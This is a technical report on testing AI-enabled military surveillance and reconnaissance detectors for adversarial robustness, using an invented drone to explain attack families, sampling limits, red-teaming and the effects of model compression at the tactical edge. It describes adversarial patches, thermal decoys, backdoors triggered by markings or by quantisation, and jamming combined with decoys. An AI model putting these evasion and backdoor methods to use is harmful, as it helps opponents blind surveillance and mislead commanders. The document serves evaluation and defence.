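# Testing AI-enabled intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance systems for adversarial robustness at the tactical edge

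## The systems, their attackers and the terms used

An AI-enabled intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) system combines sensors, software and people to collect and interpret information about an opponent or an area, and uses machine learning for part of the interpretation. The sensors may be drone cameras, satellites, radars or radio receivers. The software searches their data for things a commander should know about, such as a column of vehicles on a road that was empty yesterday. Opponents have good reason to disrupt that search, so testers try to measure adversarial robustness, which is how well a system keeps performing when someone tries to make it fail. Some of the processing now runs at the tactical edge, meaning forward positions where power, computing and communications are scarce and the opponent may be near.

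Armies turned to machine learning for surveillance because they had more video than their analysts could watch. In 2017 the US Defense Department set up Project Maven to help analysts review drone footage. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) recounts that they were searching it frame by frame for objects that might appear for only a moment. The programme has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a platform from the American software company Palantir that combines satellite images, sensor data and reports on enemy forces and helps officers choose what to strike.

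### From the sensor to the commander

A sensor produces an image, and a model called a detector draws a box around each object it finds and assigns it a class, such as "truck", and a confidence score. Tracking software then links the boxes from successive images into a path, so that thirty sightings of one truck become a single moving truck. Sensor fusion combines information from several sensors or other sources into one judgement. A thermal image, a radio intercept or a patrol's report may support the detection or count against it. The result appears on an analyst's map, and a commander decides what to do about it.

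*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025) describes such a chain in the defence of a military camp. An airborne camera watches several square kilometres around the camp. Vehicles look tiny at that scale, so the software detects objects by their movement and can only roughly estimate their class from their size. It joins the detections into paths and compares each path with restricted zones and the usual pattern of movement in the area. Two paths stand out, a fast vehicle to the south and a group of people approaching from the east. The officer on duty turns steerable cameras towards both, which show that the people are children playing and the vehicle is a truck carrying armed men.

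The camp is a design scenario from the sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. It uses existing methods, but no army has fielded it in this form. The human check in the scenario is the officer, who corrected the picture by looking through a different sensor and could also draw on radio messages that never entered the software. An opponent who wants a false picture to go uncorrected must also deceive the officer during that check, or give the officer no reason to make it.

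### An illustrative drone

The running example is an invented reconnaissance drone. It carries a colour camera, a thermal camera and an on-board vehicle detector, and it sends its detections by radio to an analyst's map. The detector takes colour images of 640 by 640 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 1,228,800 numbers per image. The camera delivers 30 images a second, one every 33 milliseconds. The detector needs 20 milliseconds to process each image, which leaves about 13 milliseconds for any other work before the next one arrives. These figures are illustrative.

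Two rates summarise how well the detector works. The miss rate is the share of real objects that it does not report. If 50 vehicles pass under the drone and the detector marks 45, the miss rate is 10 per cent. The false-alarm rate is how often the detector reports an object that is absent, and it needs a unit, such as per image or per hour. The drone processes 108,000 images an hour, so at one false vehicle in every 10,000 images, the analyst could see almost eleven false vehicles an hour unless the tracking software discards them.

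The operator of a detector sets a confidence threshold below which the detector reports nothing. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate, because the detector reports more real vehicles and also more that aren't there. A miss rate is therefore of little use without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, since any detector can reach a miss rate of zero by marking everything.

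### Accidents and attacks

An ISR system's operating conditions are the range of weather, terrain, altitude, sensor settings and targets in which its makers intend it to work. Outside that range, it may fail even without an attack. Fog can lower the contrast between a truck and the road, and the system may misclassify or miss a vehicle type that was absent from its training images.

Anneken and colleagues describe a classifier trained on the 20 best-represented classes in a database of warships. Given a photograph of a whaling ship, it scored "training ship", a fairly civilian class, at 28 per cent and "patrol boat", a military one, at 20 per cent. Both scores are well above the 5 per cent that an even spread over 20 classes would give, but neither is high enough to identify the ship's class with confidence. A heat map of the parts of the image that raised each score linked the "patrol boat"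 score to the harpoon at the bow. In the scenario built around this photograph, a warning appears on a submarine officer's screen, the officer zooms in and recognises the harpoon, and the submarine dives to avoid a collision. Anneken and colleagues chose the image to make their point, so it shows that such confusion can happen but not how often.

Accidental failures can also start well away from the detector. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the number of civilians killed at 156 and relays reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings. If those reports are right, old information passed down the chain and nobody deceived the system.

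In an attack, unlike an accident, someone chooses the failure. An opponent who learned how the harpoon affects the score could bolt a similar tube to a fishing boat or cover the gun on a patrol boat. They could also keep trying changes until one produced the wrong class with high confidence. The officer's warning would then not appear, because it depends on low confidence.

Attacks also cause more persistent errors than many accidents do. If haze makes the drone's detector miss a truck in 30 per cent of images, and each miss is independent, the chance of missing the truck in ten images in a row, a third of a second of video, is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. Real misses cluster more than that, but more images still help the tracker. A pattern painted on the truck's roof is there in all ten images, and if it works in one it will probably work in the next. A miss rate measured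 on ordinary flights is therefore weak evidence of how the detector will perform against an opponent who has prepared for it.

### Four families of attack

An attacker ultimately damages situational awareness, which is the commander's knowledge of what is in the area, where it is and what it is doing. Attackers can damage it through an ISR system in four broad ways.

One way to attack the detector is to alter its input. An attacker who can reach the image data changes some of its numbers before the detector processes them, often by amounts too small for a person to notice. An input that an attacker has altered so that the model gives a wrong output is called an adversarial input. The attacker computes the alteration from the model's internals or from its responses to trial images. On the drone, the attacker needs access to the on-board computer or the cable from the camera. The truck then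 disappears from the map or is shown as a bus, although an analyst who opened the image would still clearly see a truck.

Attacks with physical objects and decoys need no such access, because the attacker changes the scene in front of the camera. Some use adversarial patches, which are printed or displayed patterns computed to mislead a model. Others use much older devices, such as camouflage nets and inflatable tanks. A patch on a truck's roof could keep the truck off the drone's map. A dozen inflatable tanks, with small heaters inside to mislead the thermal camera, could add an armoured company that does not exist, and the commander might then use scarce reconnaissance or ammunition on the decoys.

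An attacker can corrupt the training data or the model long before the flight by tampering with the training images, their labels or the finished model file. This can plant a backdoor, also called a trojan, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, the drone's detector could pass its acceptance tests and report vehicles correctly for months, then omit every truck with an orange panel on the bonnet. A commander who has come to trust the detector would read the gap on the map as an empty road.

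Attacks on links and sensors target the equipment around the model, not the model itself. The attacker may jam the radio, send false satellite-navigation signals or dazzle the camera with a laser. The map can then be wrong even if the detector makes no mistakes. False navigation signals shift the drone's estimate of its own position, so a real truck can appear on the map two kilometres from its true position. A jammed radio leaves the analyst with an old picture that looks current.

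The families of attack require different attackers. An infantry unit can set out decoys, while electronic-warfare troops usually do the jamming with their own equipment. Planting a backdoor requires access to a supplier or to a public source of training images. An opponent capable of several of these attacks can combine them, for instance by jamming the link just as the decoys go up so that nobody can direct the drone to take a closer look.

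### How far such systems are in use in 2026

US systems have the most public information available, and Maven is the best documented of them. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said in September 2026 that Maven had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said that by then Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

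The case for heavy use in combat rests on the Iran campaign, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026). General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the total at more than 13,000 over 38 days, about 340 a day. Nearly a third of them, 4,000, were "dynamic" targets, which emerge only once aircraft are in the air. The total and the dynamic-target count come from *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready* (Lopez, 2026), a Pentagon news service article that does not mention AI. The link to Maven came five months later, when Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said at the conference Harper covered that Maven had helped the military strike those 13,000 targets.

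"Helped" can mean many things, and retellings have exaggerated the systems' role. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, the military used Maven and the language model Claude to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets on the first day. The Washington Post, as relayed by The Decoder, reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of priority, while US forces struck roughly 1,000. The 1,000 figure is a count of strikes, and nobody has published a count of the targets that began with a model's output.

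US Central Command, which ran the campaign, described a more limited role at the time. Its spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Manson that AI did the initial screening of incoming data and produced "points of interest" for human analysts to verify, but did not make targeting decisions. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports that the commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in a video in March that humans would always decide what to shoot. Neither man named a system; Manson relied on anonymous sources to identify Maven.

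In November 2026, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told a Wall Street Journal conference that developing targets relied less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite imagery and other human-led work. "We're not that sophisticated in doing these kinds of things," he said of AI-generated targets, according to the Journal's report, which the Hindustan Times reprinted. The report also says that planning for the Minab strike had involved an AI targeting system, and that Michael declined to discuss that strike.

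Michael and Stanley may disagree less than they appear to. A model can sort through a great deal of imagery and leave the choice of target to people, which is roughly what Hawkins described. Michael lists satellite imagery among the human-led sources, and Maven's tasks include scanning satellite imagery. If so, an attacker who hides a vehicle from the model still does harm, because the analysts may never look at that part of the image. The amount of harm depends on how often they look there anyway, which no published figure establishes.

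There is also little information on how accurate the models are. A War on the Rocks article about whether the Pentagon can evaluate what it deploys cites 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. These figures are second-hand, older than the campaign, and do not separate misses from false alarms. There is also no indication that anyone was trying to deceive the system during the evaluations.

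Steckler (2026) reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that AI-enabled command systems and cheap, semi-autonomous drones are changing the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East. According to the report on Michael's remarks, Ukraine expects to build eight to ten million drones this year, while the US has a stockpile of about 500,000. Those totals include drones of every type and don't show how many carry a detector.

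Most of this evidence concerns large platforms that serve commands and their staffs. There is less public evidence about detectors on board small aircraft. According to Mazol, the Pentagon was still working out how to provide computing in containers at the edge. The closest American counterpart to the illustrative drone is the Army's aided target recognition software. The Army trains it on images of relevant targets from a range of environments so that it can pick out hidden or camouflaged targets in poor conditions. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that an Army research centre has tried the software with an operational unit and adapted it for drone missions with the soldiers' help. A live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona was still to come.

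## Why exhaustive testing is infeasible and what a finite test can show

A flight test such as the one the Army plans at Yuma covers a few days of weather, one stretch of desert and a limited set of vehicles. Testers must then judge how the detector will perform in conditions they never tried. Comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

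Even comprehensive testing covers only a sample of the possible inputs. Testers fly an aircraft at selected heights and speeds and assume that its behaviour between two tested speeds lies between the two results. According to the Department of Defense, this requires a description of the conditions in which the system will operate and grounds for estimating its behaviour between and beyond the tested points. An aircraft can behave very differently close to the speed of sound, but engineers know from physics to expect the change there. No comparable theory predicts where a machine-learning model's behaviour will change.

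A Department of Defense web page from the same office, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, says more softly that comprehensive testing "has become challenging". It adds that the office has no formally approved policy yet, so test teams have advice but no binding rule. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from the Pentagon's AI office and two American research organisations, says more bluntly that "one cannot exhaustively test all conditions", and that a full test can need more data than anyone could collect.

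### The Pentagon's five reasons

The guidebook lists five reasons, and each applies to the illustrative drone.

Model outputs are unpredictable in practice. The drone's detector might find trucks reliably from 300 and 500 metres, yet miss them from 400 metres on pale gravel. Much conventional equipment fails first at the edge of its permitted conditions, so testers concentrate there. The Department of Defense warns that a model's failures can instead be scattered throughout those conditions.

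Models are also sensitive to small changes in input, which engineers call brittleness. A truck that scores 0.8 in one image may fall below the confidence threshold in the next because sunlight reflects off its windscreen. Failures are therefore hard to reproduce, since a second flight over the same truck at the same height produces slightly different pixel values, and the detector may then find the truck it missed before.

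Some models are too complex and opaque for anyone to check by reading them. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, the numbers that developers adjust during training. A tester who reads the code of ordinary software may find that it treats every altitude above 100 metres alike, and can then test one of those altitudes instead of all of them. A tester cannot learn which inputs a detector treats alike by reading its parameters.

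The drone's parameter spaces have many dimensions, meaning that many quantities can vary independently. The Department of Defense uses "parameter" for both a model's internal numbers and the conditions in which a system works. Each extra condition multiplies the number of combinations.

Finally, a model's output depends in complex ways on its training data. If most of the trucks in the training images were on roads, the detector may have learned to treat a road as evidence of a truck, and could miss one parked in a field. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) gives a similar example of a model that recognises ships by the water around them. Retraining may fix such a fault and introduce another, so test results for one version may not hold for the next.

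The Department of Defense treats the speed at which developers change these systems as a sixth difficulty. If the drone's developer retrains the detector every month, a six-month test programme ends with results for a model that the developer has since replaced several times.

Ordinary software shares some of these problems. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that engineers cannot assume any software behaves smoothly, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than when some measurable stress becomes too great. Testers can look for those combinations in the code of ordinary software, but they largely cannot do this with machine learning.

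### Counting images and conditions

The drone's detector takes 1,228,800 numbers as input for each image, and each number can have 256 values. So there are 256 to the power 1,228,800 possible images, or about 10 to the power 2,959,000.

Most of those images would look like random noise, and no camera would ever record them. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a deliberately low estimate of 10 to the power 400 for the number of 1200 by 1200 pixel images that a camera could capture. Even that is too many to test exhaustively. A drone that flew for a century without landing would record about 95 billion images, which is less than 10 to the power 11.

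Even if testers count conditions instead of images, there are too many to test exhaustively. Suppose twelve factors affect the detector: flight height, camera angle, light, haze, rain, ground cover, season, vehicle type, paint, vehicle speed, image blur and how much of the vehicle the trees hide. With five levels for each factor, there are 5^12, or 244,140,625, combinations. Testing them all at one minute each would take about 464 years, and a thirteenth factor with five levels would raise that to more than 2,300 years.

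Five levels are also a coarse division. Results at five flight heights do not establish how the detector behaves between them unless its behaviour changes smoothly, and the Department of Defense says testers cannot assume that it does. The department suggests that testers may need test points that are closer together and more widely spread than standard methods would choose. Testers can cover every pair of levels with far fewer flights, but this leaves most of the full combinations untested.

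### What a sample can show

The drone's input space is too large to test exhaustively, but its size alone does not rule out a useful estimate, because a sample can be informative even when it is a tiny share of the whole. A poll of a thousand voters works about as well in a large country as in a small one, if the pollsters choose the voters at random.

Suppose the detector fails in a fraction p of cases and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers treat a value of p as implausible if it would make this chance less than 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

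*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can rule out a rate much above 3 per cent, but has not shown that the complication never happens.

For the drone, 300 vehicles without a miss support a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the miss rate is below 1 per cent. A bound of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs. The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or worse, no more than about one in twenty 30,000-trial programmes would finish without a failure and wrongly support that bound.

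The calculation assumes that the testers drew their cases at random from the conditions of real use. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that people who build image datasets almost never do this. Instead, these builders choose categories, such as red cars on sunny days, and fill each one with whatever pictures they can find. Survey statisticians call this quota sampling, and its results can be badly wrong for anything the quotas do not control. Researchers who built new test sets for two standard image datasets, following the original procedures, found that classifiers did much worse on the new images.

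Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that there is little statistical foundation for evaluating models on images held back from training. This conclusion is stronger than their argument requires, since they allow that some settings supply something close to a random sample, such as all the X-rays that one hospital takes in a year. A drone unit could similarly record every flight over a season and select flights at random. The results would apply to that unit's area, season and habits, but might be a poor guide to a campaign elsewhere.

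### Why video frames are not separate trials

Counting each video frame as a separate trial overstates how much has been tested. A drone can record 30,000 images in less than 17 minutes, but they may all show the same six trucks on the same road in the same light. If the detector misses a truck in one image, it will probably miss it in the next, one-thirtieth of a second later.

The same difficulty arises in *Conformal Coverage Guarantees for Any Video Temporal Grounder* (2026), which concerns software that finds the moment in a video matching a written description. The paper's statistical guarantee holds in full if testers take one moment from each of many independent videos. Using several moments from the same video can weaken the guarantee, although the effect should fade as the moments are farther apart in time.

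Survey statisticians have a formula for how much such repetition reduces the information in a sample. If testers have m related images of each vehicle, and r is the correlation between failures in any two of them, the group carries as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent images. Suppose each vehicle stays in view for 30 seconds per pass, or 900 images, and r is 0.5. Each pass is then equivalent to about two independent images. An hour of video with 120 such passes contains 108,000 images, equivalent to about 240 independent ones. If the detector misses nothing in that hour, the 3/n rule gives a bound of roughly 1.25 per cent, or 1 in 80. A tester who treated every image as independent would claim 1 in 36,000.

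The value of r is invented, so testers would have to estimate it from their own flights. Counting each pass over a vehicle as one trial is simpler and safer. At ten passes an hour, 30,000 trials would take 3,000 flight hours, or about four months of flying day and night. Even those trials are not fully independent if the test keeps reusing the same few trucks.

### The limits of reliability testing

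Aviation engineers faced a much stricter version of this calculation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. They assumed that it receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with the same small probability p. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is then 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). At ten inputs a second, the requirement limits p to about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

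To estimate a rate that low from tests alone, engineers have to wait for failures. Butler and Finelli calculated that a computer that just met the requirement would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

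Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how much confidence a period of failure-free operation justifies. For an observer with no prior opinion about the software, if it has run for a time T without failure, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failure is T/(T + t). After 100 faultless flight hours, the drone would have a 91 per cent chance of completing a ten-hour mission without failure, but only an even chance of another faultless 100 hours. To have even odds of a billion faultless hours, the observer would first have to see the software run for that long without failure. Greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of how engineers designed the system.

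Testers also cannot solve the problem by correcting each fault as they find it. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure records from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so testers take increasingly long to find the remaining faults, and correcting each one improves reliability less.

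Multiplying the failure rates of separate components is another shortcut that can mislead, because the components may not fail independently. If the drone's colour and thermal cameras each led to a miss 1 per cent of the time, and the misses were independent, both would miss the same vehicle once in 10,000 times. But a truck under thick trees is hard to see with either camera. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million inputs through 27 separately written versions of one program, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. To confirm the drone's 1 in 10,000 figure, testers would need about 30,000 trials of the two cameras together with no joint misses, the same number they would need to confirm that rate for a single camera.

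A reconnaissance drone does not have to be as reliable as an airliner's controls. A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would be very good for a vehicle detector, and about 3,000 trials without a miss would support it. The lowest failure rate that testing can establish depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can carry out. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected to readers who attributed a fixed limit to them, often 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They also noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, although testers then have to trust the simulator and the method used to judge whether each answer was right. For the drone, testers would need to know how closely simulated trucks in simulated haze resemble real ones.

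### False alarms in large numbers

The drone may not need to be as reliable as an airliner on each mission, but it processes so many images that small error rates still matter. Ten flight hours produce 1,080,000 images. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per image would look excellent in a laboratory, but here it produces 1,080 false alarms, or one every 33 seconds. An analyst who looked at each for 30 seconds would spend nine of the ten hours on false alarms, leaving too little time to check anything closely, including the real vehicles.

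Tracking software can discard or merge some of these, so the count on the analyst's map also depends on how the false alarms cluster.

To average only one false alarm in ten hours without such help, the detector would need a false-alarm rate just below one in a million images. Showing that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take more than three million independent images without a false alarm.

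### Random failures and chosen failures

The sampling calculations above treat failures as random. They bound the average failure rate over cases like those tested, but an opponent can present the drone with different ones.

Suppose the detector misses every truck that has a certain pattern of stripes on its roof, and no truck in ordinary use has that pattern. Testers could fly over 30,000 trucks, see no failures and correctly report a miss rate below 1 in 10,000. An opponent who discovered the pattern could paint it on every truck in a convoy, and the detector would miss them all. The testers' figure would still be true of the trucks they had sampled. Flying over another 30,000 ordinary trucks would not expose the problem.

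Such patterns can matter even if they are rare, because failures that are rare among random inputs can still lie close to almost all of those inputs. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) reports this result for neural networks trained to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other, in a high-dimensional space. The networks classified most random points correctly, yet most of those points were close to one that the networks got wrong.

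Geometry helps to explain how this can happen. Imagine a round cap covering 0.1 per cent of the surface of an ordinary globe, where every point inside the cap stands for an error. A random point on the globe is typically about a quarter of the way round from the cap. On a sphere with 1,228,800 dimensions, one for each number in the drone's images, 99.9 per cent of all points are within 0.6 per cent of the sphere's radius of a cap with the same share of the surface. Random testing on this sphere would show a success rate of 99.9 per cent, but an attacker who could move a point that far in any direction would almost always cause an error.

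A cap is also the shape that makes an attacker change an input the most to reach an error. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) uses this kind of geometry to bound the chance that a random input has an error nearby, whatever the shape of the boundary between the classes. The result requires each class to be spread over enough of the space.

The 0.6 per cent figure does not carry over to the drone, because real photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere and an opponent who can only paint trucks cannot change an image in any direction. Even for the spheres, the weakness is avoidable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a classifier for the same problem that makes almost no errors, even under attack, because it leaves hardly any error region for an attacker to reach. The geometry shows that a classifier can rarely fail in random tests and still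 be extremely weak under attack, but testers have to examine the drone's own detector to learn whether it has that weakness.

The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, possibly by different methods. A conventional plan, with test points spread across the operating conditions, may be enough to measure the average. For the worst case, the department recommends a red team, a group that attacks the system on its owner's behalf. The team uses the result of each attempt to choose the next, looking for failures between the conventional plan's test points.

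### Measuring a named attack

Sampling remains useful in both ordinary and adversarial tests. Commanders need to know how often the detector misses vehicles when nobody is trying to deceive it. A detector that misses one ordinary truck in five needs more work before anyone spends money on testing it against attacks. Ordinary results also give testers a baseline for adversarial tests. If the detector misses a truck with a patch on its roof in 30 per cent of passes, testers cannot attribute those misses to the patch until they know how often the detector misses the same truck without it.

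Testers can also estimate how often a particular attack succeeds if they fix the attack first and then vary the conditions at random. Suppose they print one patch, put it on one type of truck and make 200 independent passes at random heights and times of day. If the detector misses the truck in 60 passes, the estimated miss rate is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 24 to 36 per cent. If it misses none in 300 passes, the 3/n rule puts the miss rate below about 1 per cent.

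Both results apply only to that patch, that type of truck and that range of conditions. An opponent who learns that the patch fails will try another, and the 300 passes give no bound on how well the next one will work. Testers can support a broader claim by sampling many patches made by the same method. They could run the same patch-making program 100 times from random starting points, test every patch, and report what fraction hide a truck. The estimate would cover opponents who use that program with similar knowledge and computing time, but not those with a better method.

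A red team's search for the worst case has no comparable error margin. Finding a pattern that hides the truck proves that the weakness exists, but if the team finds nothing after a month, a more skilled team might still succeed in the second month. Engineers cannot calculate the probability of that from the number of failed attempts, because the attempts were not a random sample of everything an opponent might try. To rule out such failures, they would need a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated set.

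## How deployment at the tactical edge changes the risk

Testers usually start with a detector on a powerful laboratory computer. The deployed version runs on a small, battery-powered processor in a drone that may come down behind the opponent's lines. Laboratory results only partly carry over to these conditions, and some of the differences help the attacker.

### How developers compress a detector

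Developers often have to shrink a detector before it will run fast enough on small hardware. One method, quantisation, stores each of the model's parameters in fewer bits than the 32 typically used. To convert a layer to 8 bits, which allow 256 values, software divides the range of the layer's parameters into equal steps and rounds each parameter to the nearest step. This shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size. If the parameters run from −1.27 to 1.27, the steps are 0.01 apart and 0.4637 becomes 0.46. One very large parameter can make the rest less precise. If the range were −12.7 to 12.7, the steps would be 0.1 apart and 0.4637 would become 0.5.

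The model's intermediate results for each image also need rounding, and their range varies from image to image. Developers often set fixed ranges by running about a thousand sample images through the model, a step called calibration. They can also simulate the rounding during training so that the model adapts to it, but this requires access to the training data and more computation.

To prune a model, developers estimate how much each part contributes to the output, delete the parts that contribute least and retrain what remains. Deleting single parameters can remove more of the model, but the scattered gaps slow down memory access. Deleting whole filters or channels suits the hardware better. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) describes early work in which pruning made two image classifiers 9 and 13 times smaller. Combining pruning with quantisation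 and compact file encoding made one of them 35 times smaller.

Compression produces a new model that resembles the original, and it can bring out hidden behaviour. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes backdoors that become active only after quantisation, so testers have to examine the compressed model itself.

### Effects on ordinary robustness

In *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) tested five sizes of YOLO12, a widely used type of detector, on clean and degraded photographs. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a detector finds more objects, raises fewer false alarms and places boxes more accurately. On clean images, 8-bit quantisation cut the smallest model's score from 0.405 to 0.333 and the largest model's from 0.551 to 0.520.

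All five 8-bit models were more sensitive to noise than their 32-bit versions. Light noise cut the smallest model's score by 29 per cent in 8-bit form and 25 per cent in 32-bit form. Blur gave mixed results. The medium-sized model lost 11.0 per cent in 8-bit form and 12.3 per cent in 32-bit form, while the largest lost 15.1 and 11.9 per cent. These percentages compare each model with its own score on clean images, so they understate the 8-bit versions' disadvantage. After blurring, the medium-sized model scored about 0.43 in 8-bit form, against 0.46 in 32-bit form.

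The 16-bit versions matched the 32-bit ones almost exactly in every condition. Karimov and colleagues describe 8-bit as the fastest format, but in their own timings 16-bit is slightly faster for all five sizes. They used a desktop graphics card, so the speed ranking could differ on a drone.

*CrowdCC* (2026) reports tests of 104 combinations of crowd-counting model and dataset on Jetson computers, which NVIDIA sells for robots and drones. Quantisation to 8 bits reduced the damage from corrupted images in 60 combinations and increased it in 44. The median change in either direction was 1.91 percentage points, compared with 0.04 for 16-bit. In 17 combinations, the 8-bit version was slower than the 16-bit one. Converting data between number formats can use up the time that the simpler arithmetic saves.

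Neither experiment involved an attacker, but both give the drone's testers good reason to try a 16-bit version of the detector first, and to expect 8-bit quantisation to change its robustness in a direction the testers cannot predict.

### Effects on resistance to attack

Quantised models can look safer under attack than they are. Many attacks follow the gradient, which measures how quickly the model's output changes as each pixel changes. Rounding makes the output change in jumps instead of smoothly. The gradient is zero between jumps and undefined at them, so the attack has nothing to follow, even if a small change to the image would still cause an error. *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) warned that this effect could give "a false sense of security".

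In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) avoided the steps that quantisation creates in a model's output by computing their attack on a smooth copy of the model. The attack cut an 8-bit image classifier's accuracy from 85.3 to 38.0 per cent and the 32-bit version's from 84.8 to 40.2 per cent. In earlier results that they quote, an attack that estimates the gradient from repeated trials lowered the 32-bit version's accuracy by 63.6 points but did not affect the 8-bit version's. A tester who used only the earlier attack would have wrongly concluded that the 8-bit model was immune.

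In Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, quantisation made undefended image classifiers more accurate under attack but made classifiers trained to resist attacks less accurate. Under a gradient attack, an undefended 32-bit classifier was right 3 per cent of the time, a version quantised after training 8 per cent and a version that had adapted to the rounding during training 53 per cent. Among classifiers trained to resist attacks, the 32-bit version did best, at 75 per cent, and the one quantised after training did worst, at 63 per cent. Most of that 12-point gap was present without an attack, because quantisation had lowered this classifier's ordinary accuracy by 13 points.

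Adversarial patches often survive quantisation. Guesmi and colleagues made patches using 32-bit classifiers and tested them on 8-bit versions. With one patch method, the success rate fell from 84 to 82 per cent on one classifier and from 96 to 42 per cent on another. Quantisation could also make a patch less effective against the drone's detector, but nobody could rely on that without testing it.

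There is less evidence on pruning, and it is no more consistent. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) reports that most classifiers withstood attacks better after light pruning, while *Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers* (2022) found pruned models more sensitive. In *NumbOD* (2024), an attack on object detectors kept working at every pruning rate up to 80 per cent. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) offers a theory that could explain some of the disagreement. Under this theory, a compressible model is easier to attack if its layers strongly amplify changes in certain directions, because an attacker can exploit that amplification. Some pruning methods indirectly limit it.

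A change of hardware can also change the kind of failure. *Fluently Lying* (2026) compares a small conventional detector with a spiking one, which computes with brief pulses. Under the same attack, the conventional detector lost 99.6 per cent of its detections. The spiking detector lost only 29 per cent, but the quality of its remaining detections fell sharply. A tester who counted only lost detections would rate the spiking detector much safer, even though it could put many errors on an analyst's map.

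### Comparing the laboratory and fielded versions

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational testing (realistic use by the intended users) and live-fire testing (how well a system survives attack). Testers must evaluate the model in its planned environment and consider the "potential effects of AI model compression or conversion" where they apply. The clause doesn't limit how much compression or conversion may change the model. It also lets testers use a simulated environment, which may not reproduce the drone's processor exactly.

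*AERIAL* (2026) compared a simulated 8-bit classifier of brain signals with the same model running on a Jetson. Their accuracy was almost equal, at 59.2 and 59.0 per cent respectively, but they gave the same answer only 97.4 per cent of the time.

The manual recommends differential testing, in which testers compare the outputs of similar implementations and treat disagreements as signs of a fault. For the drone, they could run both versions of the detector on the same 1,000 images of trucks. If the laboratory version finds 950 trucks and the fielded version finds 945, the miss rate rises only from 5 to 5.5 per cent. But if the fielded version misses 25 trucks that the laboratory version found, and finds 20 that the laboratory version missed, the two disagree on 45 images. Testers can then check whether the 25 new misses have something in common, such as a paint colour, that an opponent could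 copy. They should also run every attack on both versions, whichever version it was computed on.

### Capture and copying

An opponent who recovers a crashed drone may be able to read the detector model from the drone's storage. They would then have white-box access to the model's internals and could compute attacks on it directly. With black-box access, they could only send it inputs and see its outputs.

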